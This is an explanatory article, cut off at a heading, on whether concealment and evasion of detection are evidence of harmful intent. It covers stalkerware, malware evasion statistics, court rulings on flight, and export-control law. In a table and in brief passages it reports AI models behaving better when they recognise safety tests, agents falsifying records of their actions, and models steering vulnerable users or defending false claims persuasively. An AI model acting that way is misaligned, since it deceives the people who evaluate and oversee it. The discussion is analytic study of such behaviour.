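# Evasion of detection as evidence of malicious intent in AI products and agents

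## What counts as evading detection, and whose intent is in question?

Concealment is any feature or action that keeps a system's presence, nature or conduct from someone who would otherwise notice it. Evasion of detection is concealment aimed at a specific check, such as an alert on a phone, a malware scanner, a safety test or a human reviewer. Courts, regulators, app stores and the researchers who test AI models often take concealment by software or AI agents (programs built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as a sign of a harmful purpose. This inference, based on the common idea that people with nothing to hide don't bother hiding, is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong.

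Parents who want to monitor a child's phone can install an app from Google's store or "sideload" one from a vendor's website. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 Android apps of each kind. Of the sideloaded apps, 17 appeared on the child's phone under a false name such as "Settings" or "WiFi Service", and 17 had an innocuous icon. The buyer can follow the phone's messages, call history and location, while the person carrying it sees what looks like part of the operating system. None of the 20 store apps was disguised this way, but Google bans such disguises, so their absence is weaker evidence about the apps' makers than it may seem.

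The app Bright Sky has the same kind of disguise. Its makers chose a name and logo that would pass for a weather app, as Get West London reported. The Vodafone Foundation launched it in 2018 with Hestia, a British crisis charity, to give people in abusive relationships advice and contact details for support services. Vodafone says it has more than a million users in 13 countries. In the South African version, users can also set a decoy icon (weather, calendar or game), according to Vodacom's *Bright Sky*, and the store listing, Vodafone Foundation's *Bright Sky SA*, advises them to "always use covert mode". Survivors have suggested similar disguises. In *Women survivors of intimate partner violence talk about using e-health during pregnancy*, a focus-group study, women proposed disguising a safety app as a guide to the stages of pregnancy, so that a suspicious partner who opened it would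 find something unrelated. Doria, Ausman and colleagues (2021) reviewed seven studies in *Women's experiences of safety apps for sexualized violence* and found similar recommendations for bland names and icons that users can change.

### Who is kept from noticing

On a phone's home screen the two disguises are nearly interchangeable, so the technique alone reveals little. It helps more to ask whom the disguise fools. The monitor's disguise fools the person who carries the phone and whose messages leave it. Bright Sky's user knows about the disguise, switches it on, and needs it against a partner who picks up the phone. Concealment can work against at least six audiences:

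| Who is kept from noticing | Example |
|---|---|
| The person affected | A monitoring app that appears as "Settings" on the phone whose messages it copies |
| Bystanders | People in the room when the app's buyer remotely switches on the phone's microphone |
| Security software | A vendor's instruction to turn off the phone's malware scanner before installing |
| A website or an employer | An AI agent that browses a shop's site as though it were a human customer |
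| A regulator or evaluator | An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a safety test |
| The developer | An agent that falsifies the record of what it did |

One product can hide from several of these at once. Besides the false names, Maier and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 sideloaded apps came with instructions to disable Google Play Protect, the scanner on Android phones, which might otherwise flag the app as malicious. When they ran the scanner themselves, it flagged 13 of the 20. So at least four apps came with instructions to disable a scanner that did not flag them in this test.

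Security professionals have begun to classify switching off a scanner separately from slipping past it. MITRE, the US organisation behind ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, used to file both under "Defense Evasion". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that it split the category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* describes stealth as hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour, and impairment as disabling or degrading security controls. A fake "WiFi Service" is therefore stealth, while the instruction to turn off Play Protect is impairment.

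Knowing who an app is hidden from doesn't settle whether the hiding is acceptable, and authorities have set different rules for hiding apps from children. Google's 2020 *Stalkerware* policy requires even apps for parents to show a persistent notification whenever they run. The US Federal Trade Commission was more lenient in its settlement with the app maker Retina-X, which required an icon bearing the app's name but let parents remove the icon from their own children's phones.

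### Silence, confidentiality and privacy

Hiding something requires an act, such as drawing a false icon or writing the instructions for it. Criminal law punishes silence less readily because silence requires no act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US criminal statutes, a failure to act creates liability by itself only if the statute defining the offence makes it sufficient or another law imposes a duty to act.

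The sideloaded apps include examples of both silence and hiding. Ten of the vendors had privacy policies that covered only their websites, so parents had no policy explaining what the app itself did with a child's data. This silence is a legal problem because the EU's data-protection law requires vendors to state what they collect. The "WiFi Service" label is a form of hiding, whether or not a law requires disclosure.

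Silence can count as hiding something when it defeats a check that somebody has set up. The US Supreme Court considered an example in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to study whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The lawyer missed the French company's US patent and cleared the design. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, treated Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer as more telling than its choice to copy a fryer sold abroad, which bore no US patent markings. The omission made the lawyer's search much less likely to succeed, even though Pentalpha had not lied or disguised anything.

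Confidentiality also differs from evasion, because the outsider knows that something is being withheld. If a company refuses to publish its source code, people can still ask for it, take their business elsewhere or go to court. Someone who mistakes a monitoring app for a system setting does not know there is anything to ask about.

Privacy tools are harder to separate out because many of them do conceal things. *Apps Reviewed*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), lists MySudo, which cuts the link between people's online accounts and their personal details, and Aspire, a safety app that looks like a news app. Both count as concealment under the broad definition, but a privacy tool hides its user's own life from others, whereas a covert monitor hides from people something that is happening to them. Bright Sky blurs this distinction a little because it has a journal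 in which users can log incidents of abuse in audio or video, and this may record an abusive partner without their knowledge. Few people would call that stalking, but that judgment depends on the recording's purpose, which can't be inferred from the concealment alone.

### Built-in and learned concealment

Built-in concealment is concealment that a person designed into a product, such as a false icon. It tends to leave a trail of design files, marketing copy and instruction sheets, and an investigator can ask the designer what it was for. Learned concealment is concealment that an AI agent shows although nobody designed it in, usually as a result of training. For example, developers train chat models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If raters tend to prefer agreement and confidence, training strengthens both, even when the model is wrong and a franker answer would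 have revealed the error.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) collects both deliberate and unintended examples. In the deliberate case, operators prompted mental-health support apps to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. In the unintended cases, training meant to make models helpful made some of them more persuasive when defending incorrect claims, and earlier researchers had found that a model could answer most people properly while subtly steering its advice to users who seemed vulnerable.

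The text of an answer often doesn't show whether concealment was built in or learned. Using scripted prompts and two small, unmodified models, Srivastav and colleagues produced all ten kinds of "hidden intentions" in their classification. They also found at least one instance of each kind in every publicly available model they tested for it. The word "intentions" is too strong for some of these results. The ten kinds include excessive hedging and needless refusals, the researchers wrote their prompts to elicit the behaviour, and one example of commercial manipulation is a tiny model's garbled reference to a "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The results are decent evidence that a model's output can sway readers without their noticing, but poor evidence of any intent to sway them. Distinguishing built-in from learned concealment requires records from outside the conversation, especially the operator's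 instructions to the model and its training history.

### Whose intent

Even built-in concealment involves several parties. Buyers of mSpy, one of the sideloaded monitors, have to switch on its false icon, and Bright Sky's covert mode is also off by default. The maker built the option, a seller may have advertised it, and the user chose it, perhaps for reasons that neither of the others foresaw. In its case against the monitoring company SpyFone, the FTC (2021) alleged that the company gave buyers instructions for hiding the app from the person using the phone. That kind of allegation bears on the seller's state of mind, regardless of what any one buyer wanted.

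US prosecutors who pursue a provider for its customers' crimes generally have to prove that the provider meant to help. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, contrasts the cases against Backpage and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, allegedly edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on rewording them to get past the site's own moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty and prosecutors won convictions against three more. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. The guide argues that Backpage's coaching was useful only to people advertising something illegal, while FedEx's delivery service was useful to anyone. Two cases are weak support for a rule, and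 the government never explained why it dropped the FedEx case. Still, the test applies fairly well to disguises. A fake icon on a monitoring app falls somewhere between the two cases, because it helps a jealous partner and also the parent of a teenager who keeps deleting the app.

The last candidate is the agent itself. Whether an AI agent can have intentions of its own is disputed, and theories disagree about what would count. The *Model Penal Code* is of little help, because its definition of "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but doesn't mention software. For now, when an agent hides something that nobody designed it to hide, the legal question is what its developer or operator knew. The distinction between built-in and learned concealment can therefore weaken over time, because a developer who finds learned concealment in testing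 and releases the model unchanged can no longer claim to have been unaware of it.

### What the law means by intent

The *Model Penal Code* also provides the standard American legal terms for states of mind. People act with *purpose* when they consciously aim for a result. The Code equates *intent* with purpose, although some other laws also count knowledge as intent. A purpose usually still counts if it is conditional, so someone who builds a program to hide only when a scanner is running still intends it to hide.

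Prosecutors have to prove the required state of mind separately for each element of an offence, and careless arguments about hiding tend to go wrong at this step. Whoever drew the monitor's fake WiFi icon hid it on purpose, as did whoever drew Bright Sky's weather logo, but the hiding alone doesn't prove that either of them intended harm.

A person has *knowledge* of a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They have knowledge of a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe otherwise. A company with tens of thousands of customers for a covert monitor might be practically certain that some of them spy on adults, without knowing that any particular buyer does. Whether that is enough depends on the offence, and for helping someone else commit a crime it usually isn't, as the Backpage and FedEx comparison suggests.

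Under the Supreme Court's test in the Pentalpha case, *wilful blindness* requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts then treat the defendant as having known. Recklessness is a lesser state, in which a person sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk and carries on regardless. Negligence is less again, since the negligent person should have seen the risk but didn't. A vendor who suspects that most buyers are spying on partners and tells support staff to stop recording what customers say may be wilfully blind, while a vendor who never considered how buyers use the product is at most negligent.

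### The roles concealment can play in a rule

Lawmakers and app stores can put concealment to use in five ways.

- It can be part of the definition of a forbidden thing, as in Google's policy, where the lack of a persistent notification helps to make monitoring code "stalkerware".
- It can be evidence of intent, which a judge or jury weighs along with everything else, as with Pentalpha's silence.
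- It can raise a presumption that the accused may rebut: the court assumes a harmful purpose until the maker shows an innocent one.
- It can be an offence in itself, punishable whatever the purpose behind it.
- It can be a reporting trigger. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside tests designed to elicit this, as a "critical safety incident", according to the California Assembly's analysis. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report one, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

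## How much does hiding raise the odds of a harmful purpose?

Concealment is evidence of a harmful purpose only if harmful products hide more often than harmless ones. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more often: it is the share of harmful cases that hide, divided by the share of harmless cases that hide. A ratio of 1 means that hiding tells an investigator nothing. Above 1, hiding counts towards harm, but how far it should move anyone also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful before anyone has looked for hiding. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, combines the two. It is easiest to use in odds:

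$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{hides})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{hides})}=\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{hides}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{hides}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The odds that a product is harmful, given that it hides, equal the odds before anyone knew whether it hides, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

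Suppose that 1% of 10,000 programs are malicious, and that 40% of the malicious programs hide, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 40/5 = 8, so hiding raises the odds that a program is malicious from 1:99 to 8:99. Most programs that hide are still harmless, because 40 of the 100 malicious programs hide and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones do. Only about 7.5% of the 535 programs that hide are malicious.

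If 30% of the programs are malicious instead, and the total and the rate of hiding in each group stay the same, then 1,200 malicious programs and 350 harmless ones hide, so about 77% of the hiders are malicious. With a likelihood ratio of 8, a program that hides has a 50% chance of being malicious when the base rate is one in nine, or about 11%.

Not hiding is very weak evidence that a program is harmless, because 60% of the malicious programs in this example don't hide either. Finding no sign of hiding lowers the chance that a program is malicious from the 1% base rate to 0.6%, or from the 30% base rate to about 21%.

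The base rate of malware depends heavily on where a program came from. Almost all files on a newly installed copy of Windows are harmless, while attachments to unsolicited emails are much more likely to be malicious. An analyst can also count the same evidence twice. If a scanner sends the analyst only files that hide, the share of malware in the queue already reflects the hiding, so multiplying by the likelihood ratio for hiding counts it again.

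### What researchers have measured

The best measurements concern Windows programs, and they give smaller likelihood ratios than the invented 8. Some of the smallest are for packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that nobody can read its code directly until it runs. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a commercial anti-malware vendor had collected from customers over three years. It found packing in 75% of the malicious files and as many as 50% of the harmless ones. The ratio is roughly 1.5, but the method misses some packed files in both groups. The paper also cites an earlier study by Rahbarinia and colleagues of 3 million web downloads in 2014, in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones used known packers. That gives a ratio of 1.07, which made packing close to worthless as evidence.

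Which packer a file uses may be better evidence of malice than the fact that it is packed. Of the 69 packers in the 2014 downloads, more than half appeared in both malicious and harmless files, but a few appeared only in malware.

Active evasion of analysis is more informative than packing. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) measures it with a tool that runs a program and records which of 53 known techniques for detecting or obstructing analysis the program uses. When a technique would expose the tool, the tool gives the program a false answer so that it keeps running and reveals any further techniques. The study covered 183,340 Windows programs, including 9,871 harmless ones from a curated software catalogue, and counted a program as evasive if it used at least one technique.

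By that standard, 8.4% of the harmless programs were evasive, compared with 32.0% of malware samples from 2016 and 40.4% of those from 2020. This gives likelihood ratios of about 3.8 and 4.8. Only 29.6% of malware from targeted campaigns was evasive, which is surprising because its makers are presumably among the more skilled.

The table puts these rates through Bayes' rule at the two base rates from the worked example.

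| What counts as hiding | Malicious programs that hide | Harmless programs that hide | Likelihood ratio | Malicious share of hiders at a 1% base rate | Malicious share of hiders at a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 5% | 8 | 7.5% | 77% |
| Evasion of analysis, 2020 malware (Maffia and colleagues) | 40.4% | 8.4% | 4.8 | 4.6% | 67% |
| Evasion of analysis, 2016 malware (Maffia and colleagues) | 32.0% | 8.4% | 3.8 | 3.7% | 62% |
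| Packing, vendor's files (Aghakhani and colleagues) | 75% | up to 50% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 39% |
| Packing, 2014 downloads (Rahbarinia and colleagues) | 58% | 54% | 1.07 | 1.1% | 32% |

The base rates in the table are still invented. The datasets can't supply real ones, because researchers choose how many malicious and harmless programs to include. About 95% of the programs in the evasion study were malicious, so a naive count would make nearly every program that hides look malicious.

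The 8.4% rate for harmless programs is the least reliable of the measured rates, and because it is the divisor, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. Half of the harmless programs failed to start, mostly because supporting files were missing, and the percentage covers only those that ran. Maffia and colleagues had also removed every candidate for the harmless group that more than two antivirus products flagged, which excluded hacking and scanning tools. They reasoned that such tools aren't typical harmless software, which is fair, but some of them are legitimate and probably hide more than most harmless programs do. If the true rate were twice as high, the ratio for 2020 would fall from 4.8 to 2.4.

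The result also depends on what the researchers counted as evasion. Their tool originally flagged four common actions, such as reading the position of the mouse pointer, that malware can use to work out whether a real person is at the computer. They tested these by running programs twice, once with accurate information about the computer and once with false information. In about 92% of cases the program behaved the same way both times, so it wasn't using the answer to decide whether to hide. Harmless programs read the pointer's position to place a pop-up menu, for example. The researchers therefore dropped all four actions from their count. The most common of the four appeared in more than 55% of the programs in every dataset, including the harmless one, so its likelihood ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if every piece of malware had used it.

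Estimates of the share of malware that is evasive can vary widely with the definition of evasion. Maffia and colleagues list earlier studies whose estimates range from 0.03%, for techniques aimed at one particular analysis system, to 81%, for any technique that detects virtual machines (simulated computers on which analysts often run suspect files).

Particular techniques can be much better evidence of a harmful purpose than evasion in general. Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, catalogued 92 techniques, looked for them in 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019, and compared the results with popular legitimate programs. Only some of the techniques were specific to malware. The prevalence of evasive malware rose by only 12% over the decade, but the mix of techniques changed a great deal, so a likelihood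 ratio for one technique can go out of date. Checking for virtual machines became less common in malware between 2016 and 2020. Maffia and colleagues suggest that this is because many companies now run their real servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided virtual machines would avoid its own targets.

### When scanners treat hiding as guilt

Some commercial scanners in effect treat hidden code as malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 of Microsoft's own programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 and packed them, without otherwise changing them, using a commercial product that legitimate software companies use. They then submitted the packed files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of the 613 as malicious.

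The researchers then reproduced the mistake in the laboratory. They trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) on unpacked harmless programs and packed malicious ones, and it misclassified 23.4% of packed harmless programs as malware. In another experiment, the harmless training examples were all packed with one set of packers and the malicious ones with a different set. The classifier learned to label programs by their packer, regardless of what the programs did. It performed much better when trained on harmless and malicious programs from the same range of packers, though it still performed poorly on packers that weren't in its training data.

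This should also lower confidence in the measured ratios, because researchers often use scanner verdicts to decide which programs are malware. In the evasion study, a file qualified for the 2016–2020 malware samples if at least ten antivirus products flagged it. Most of the packed Windows files would have passed that test. Popular software is probably mislabeled less often, since scanner makers get to know it, but counting harmless programs that hide as malware makes hiding look more incriminating than it is. In the other direction, malware that hid well enough to fool the scanners never entered the samples, so the true rate of hiding among malware may be higher than 40%. It's hard to say which error is bigger.

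Microsoft's published criteria for Windows, as they stood in December 2024, are more discriminating than the scanners in the packing experiment. The company uses the label "evasion software" for programs that actively try to escape notice by security tools, for instance by acting differently when one is running. It classes this as a "potentially unwanted application", a category that it expressly separates from malware. Other kinds of hiding fall on the malware side of the line:

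- An "obfuscator" hides its code and purpose so that security software has more trouble detecting or removing it.
- "Tampering software" includes tools that disable or uninstall security products.
- "Unwanted software", which despite its mild name Microsoft counts as malware, includes programs that fail to show clearly when they are active, and such programs may try to disguise their presence.

Under these criteria, a program that hides from the computer's user may get a worse label than one that hides only from a scanner. That makes sense if the aim is to keep users in control of their machines, which is the reason Microsoft gives for its "unwanted software" category. The boundary between an obfuscator and evasion software is much less clear. Both make detection harder, and the definitions seem to differ mainly in whether the program has a harmful purpose to hide, which is what an investigator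 might have hoped to learn from the hiding.

### Why honest software hides

The most common honest reason for hiding is to protect something valuable from copying. A company may not want competitors to read its code, or customers to remove the part that checks for a licence. Game publishers buy "protectors" to slow down pirates. These products combine packing with encryption and checks for debuggers (tools for stepping through a running program). Malware authors buy them too, because they also slow down antivirus analysts. Developers of anti-cheat software, which catches online game players who use unauthorised aids, hide how it works so that cheat makers can't easily design around it. Packing itself began as a way to save disk space, not to keep anything secret.

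Scanner makers can't simply exempt legitimate programs that hide their code. Aghakhani and colleagues describe how other researchers got a commercial AI-based scanner to pass known malware by making it resemble a game. If a scanner is lenient towards games, malware authors have a reason to imitate them, but a strict scanner raises false alarms about real games.

Software hidden for an honest reason can still cause harm, as happened with the record company Sony BMG in 2005. It sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software when customers played them on a Windows computer. The software included a rootkit, a component that alters the operating system to hide chosen files and processes, which made the copy protection hard to find and remove. Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, discovered it on his own computer that October and published his findings. The rootkit hid any file whose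 name began with a certain prefix, whoever had put it there, so within weeks malware writers were using it to hide their own programs. Sony BMG recalled the discs, and in 2007 it settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Sony BMG had a lawful aim, to restrict copies of its own music, so an investigator who asked only about purpose would have to class its hiding as harmless. Yet the software made customers' computers less secure, and they hadn't knowingly accepted it. The likelihood ratio can help an investigator judge a maker's purpose, but a maker with no criminal purpose can still do a lot of damage.

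### How courts reason from hiding to guilt

Courts have argued about whether evasion suggests guilt for much longer than security companies have, usually because an accused person ran away or covered something up. Under older English law the inference was automatic. A man who fled a felony charge forfeited his goods even if the jury acquitted him, and Parliament did not formally end the practice until the reign of George IV.

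The leading American warning against treating concealment as proof of guilt is the Supreme Court's 1896 decision in *Hickory v. United States*. Sam Hickory admitted that he had shot a deputy marshal who came to arrest him, hauled the body to a ravine, and hidden the marshal's saddle and pistol, but he said that the marshal had fired first. The trial judge told the jurors that an innocent man has nothing to conceal and presented as an axiom the proverb that "the wicked flee when no man pursueth". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that jurors may weigh concealment together with the other evidence, but that concealment isn't conclusive and creates no legal presumption of guilt.

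Hickory's case shows how a likelihood ratio can be lower than it looks. He admitted the killing, so the jury had to choose between murder and self-defence. Someone who has killed a marshal in self-defence, and doubts that anyone will believe him, has almost as much reason to hide the body as a murderer does. Hiding the body would therefore be strong evidence that Hickory was involved in the death, which he admitted, but weak evidence that the killing was murder.

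The opinion also retells an older case of a man accused of murdering his niece, who had vanished. He was innocent but frightened, so he brought another girl to court and claimed she was the niece. The court discovered the deception and convicted him, and the real niece later turned up alive.

In *Alberty v. United States*, three months after *Hickory*, the Supreme Court reversed another murder conviction from the same trial court. The defendant had left for St Louis a day or two after the killing and gone back to using his father's surname. The Court said an innocent person might run because they feared arrest, didn't want to testify, or wanted to avoid the humiliation of a public trial or the trouble and cost of a defence. The judge had erred by letting the jury presume guilt from flight alone.

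In *United States v. Myers* (1977), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit divided the reasoning into steps. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Jackson* (1978) adopted the same analysis. For flight to show guilt, a jury has to draw four inferences:

1. The defendant's behaviour really was flight.
2. The defendant fled because of a guilty conscience.
3. The guilty conscience was about the crime charged, and not about something else.
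4. The defendant felt guilty about that crime because he had committed it.

All four inferences have to be right. If each had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it (another invented figure), the chance that all four were right would be about 41%. Because all four are needed, the Eleventh Circuit has approved a jury instruction about flight only where every inference is "sturdily supported". The Fifth Circuit was still using the four inferences as its test in 1993. The judges in *Myers* noted that critics find no support in common experience for the steps from flight to a guilty conscience and from a guilty conscience to actual guilt.

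In both cases, an earlier step in the inference failed. Larry Myers, a suspect in a Florida bank robbery, hurried away from a shopping centre when a man he didn't know ran towards him. The man was a plainclothes federal agent, but Myers may not have known that. Quimbee's *United States v. Myers* recounts that Myers then robbed a second bank, in Pennsylvania, before travelling to California. Anything he did to avoid the police there could therefore have come from guilt about that robbery.

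When drug agents knocked at Jerome Jackson's front door in Chicago in February, he ran out the back wearing only his trousers. He said he was taking the dog out. The Seventh Circuit didn't believe him, but it still reversed his conviction for a heroin sale. The sale had taken place three and a half months earlier, and nothing showed that Jackson knew the agents had come about it. He was plainly running from something, but the prosecution couldn't connect his flight to that sale.

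The inference can fail at each of these steps for software too. A program that reads the position of the mouse pointer may not be hiding at all. One that does hide may be hiding from pirates, and its makers may not believe they are doing anything wrong. Sony BMG presumably expected customers to object to its copy protection, but that doesn't mean it knew the software would let other people's malware hide. The packed Windows files suggest how the last step can fail. A company whose honest program keeps setting off scanners has a motive to evade them, much like an innocent person who runs because the police seem likely to arrest the wrong man.

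### Hiding something and the reason for hiding it

Police in southern Texas stopped Humberto Fidel Regalado Cuellar in 2004 as he drove erratically towards Mexico. They found nearly $81,000, wrapped in plastic bags and duct tape, in a secret compartment under the rear floor of his Volkswagen Beetle. Someone had spread animal hair in the back, apparently to mask the smell of marijuana, and seemed to have splashed mud on the outside to cover signs of recent bodywork. A jury convicted Cuellar under the federal money-laundering statute, which makes it a crime to take illegal proceeds out of the country knowing that the transport is "designed" to conceal details such as their source or ownership.

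Cuellar deliberately hid the money he was transporting, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction in *Regalado Cuellar v. United States* (2008). The justices read "designed" as referring to the purpose of the trip, so the prosecution had to prove that he was moving the money in order to hide it. Showing that he hid it during the trip was not enough because, as Justice Thomas wrote, "how one moves the money is distinct from why one moves the money." The government's own expert had testified that the purpose was to pay the leaders of the smuggling operation.

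The opinion gives two examples to distinguish how people carry money from why they carry it. One person might hide illegal money while taking it to the police, with no criminal intent. Another might carry money abroad openly, intending to put it beyond the reach of investigators. A rule based only on how people carried the money would catch the first person and miss the second.

*Cuellar* is a narrow ruling. The Court was interpreting one criminal statute, under which prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and it accepted that the secret compartment was good evidence that Cuellar wanted to get the cash across the border unseen. A separate law on cash smuggling makes concealment part of the offence if the smuggler also means to evade a currency report. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, added that the conviction might have stood if prosecutors had shown that people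 in the trade commonly know that moving dirty money to Mexico makes it harder to trace. A jury could then have inferred that the planners intended this effect and that the courier knew it.

Justice Alito's suggestion applies well to software. Proof that a developer went to great lengths to hide a program's code shows that the developer didn't want people to read it. To infer why, an investigator needs to know what people who use that method are generally trying to do. A likelihood ratio summarises that kind of knowledge.

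### What makes the inference stronger

The inference gets stronger mainly when harmless products would have little reason to hide in the same way. Since the likelihood ratio has the harmless rate at the bottom, shrinking that rate can help a great deal even when the technique is rare among harmful products. Suppose that 4% of malicious programs use some technique and only 0.1% of harmless ones do. The ratio is 40, and at a base rate of 1% it lifts the chance of malice to about 29%, far above the 7.5% in the first example, although the technique there was ten times as common among malicious programs. (These figures are invented too, but techniques that Galloro and colleagues found to be specific to malware are natural candidates.)

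The most important factor is whom the hiding is aimed at. Packing hides code from everybody, including competitors and pirates, so it has many possible honest explanations. A check for debuggers is aimed at people who take programs apart, a group that includes both pirates and antivirus analysts. A program that suppresses unwanted behavior only while a malware scanner is examining it has a much narrower target. Copy protection doesn't obviously require this, so the main honest explanation left is that the maker feared a false alarm. That explanation is weaker if the maker could have dealt with the problem openly, for example by submitting the software to Microsoft for analysis, but didn't try. The false "WiFi Service" label on a monitoring app is also hard to explain as protection against pirates, because it deceives the person whose messages the app copies.

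Timing is a weaker clue for software than for people. The judges in *Myers* thought flight was most trustworthy as evidence when it was instinctive, "like flinching", straight after the crime or accusation. A program has no instincts, but it can check its surroundings before doing anything else, and Maffia and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the evasive malware did little that was visible from outside until its checks were over. But 64% of the harmless programs that made such checks made the first one in the opening tenth of the run, against 47% of malware. A game that checks for piracy before it loads would fit this pattern. A better equivalent of instinctive flight might be a maker altering a product just after a new check has begun to catch it, and changing only the part that the check detects.

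Effort is good evidence that the hiding was deliberate. It is weaker evidence of the reason, as Cuellar's case showed, because honest companies also pay to protect valuable things. It is most useful when the hiding takes more effort than any honest purpose would justify, or when the maker gives up sales or speed to keep it. Counting techniques is a poor way to measure effort. Evasive programs from the 2020 malware used 2.1 techniques on average and evasive harmless programs used 1.3, but one harmless program used 12. Off-the-shelf protectors come with many techniques built in, so a dozen techniques may come from buying one product.

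For the same reason, an investigator can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs. Two independent signs with a ratio of 8 each would have a combined ratio of 64 and raise a 1% base rate to about 39%. But if both signs come from the same protector, the second adds almost nothing. Signs from different sources together raise the odds more. An example is a false name on the screen combined with an instruction from the vendor to switch off the scanner and marketing aimed at people who want to spy on a partner.

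Finally, an innocent explanation has to account for the full extent of the hiding, which investigators can check. A wish to prevent copying explains why Sony BMG would make its own protection files hard to find. It doesn't explain why the cloaking software could hide anyone's files, though that looks more like carelessness than malice, or why the company failed to tell customers about the software.

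## How does the law on malware and hacking tools treat concealment?

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement came close to defining a class of harmful software by its concealment. The Arrangement's 42 member states (SIPRI, 2026) agree on export controls for weapons and dual-use goods, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A company needs a government licence to export a controlled item, and each state applies the controls through its own law.

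Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the 2013 entry to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Britain and France negotiated the addition. The drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware that its maker marketed to secret police agencies, as Just Security reported. They called the class "intrusion software" and gave it two conditions, both of which a program has to meet:

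- Its maker "specially designed or modified" it so that it would "avoid detection" by "monitoring tools", or so that it would defeat "protective countermeasures".
- It extracts or alters data, or it modifies the "standard execution path" of another program so that outsiders can make that program run their instructions.

Monitoring tools include antivirus products, according to *Problematic Wassenaar Definitions* (Sean, 2015), a post on the blog of the antivirus company F-Secure. Protective countermeasures are features such as sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach on a computer. So hiding is one of two ways to meet the first condition, but it is never enough by itself.

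The definition also excludes some software, including debuggers and digital rights management software, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the American version. Sony BMG's rootkit would probably have been excluded because it hid copy protection, even though it hid from the computers' owners.

### Why defenders objected

Wassenaar's members put export controls on the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, apparently so that malware researchers could go on exchanging samples. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* that this approach made things worse, because researchers also need to exchange the tools that find and demonstrate flaws automatically.

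Bratus and colleagues mainly complained that defenders use the same techniques as attackers. Microsoft's Detours library lets developers intercept and change what other programs do. Companies use it to patch, monitor and debug software, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran. Bratus and colleagues thought the list of exclusions was too short to cover tools like these. They even doubted that a component of a debugger would count as a debugger without its graphical interface.

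Most of these examples bear on the second condition. Detours doesn't look "specially designed" to escape a scanner, and the argument that it meets the first condition is thinner. It rests on the words about countermeasures: someone who patches a program while it is running may have to work around a security feature, and a judge could call that defeating it. The complaint is persuasive about the definition as a whole, but it isn't much of an argument that harmless tools hide. (The measurements by Maffia and colleagues are better evidence for that.)

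Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, criticized the idea of a purely technical definition. The drafters wanted to describe what software can do, so that nobody would have to judge what it was for. But a program's "standard" path is just the path its developers meant it to follow, and there is no general way to work that out from the code. The definition therefore still depends on intent, but on the intent of the wrong people, those who wrote the program under attack rather than the intruding one. Bratus also pointed out that defenders routinely have to defeat protective measures, because ransomware uses them to prevent its own removal.

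The wording about detection has a related weakness, because whoever applies the definition must still decide what the maker intended. A scanner may miss a program because its maker designed it to avoid detection or because the scanner has not been programmed to recognise it, and "specially designed" covers only the first case.

As a replacement, Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software that, without informed permission, sends out data it didn't create. The test would then have been whether the person whose data leaves the machine was unaware, rather than the scanner's operator, which seems much closer to what the drafters cared about. But their definition accepts permission from "a user or administrator" of the device, and a jealous partner who set up the phone could claim to be one.

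### The American detour

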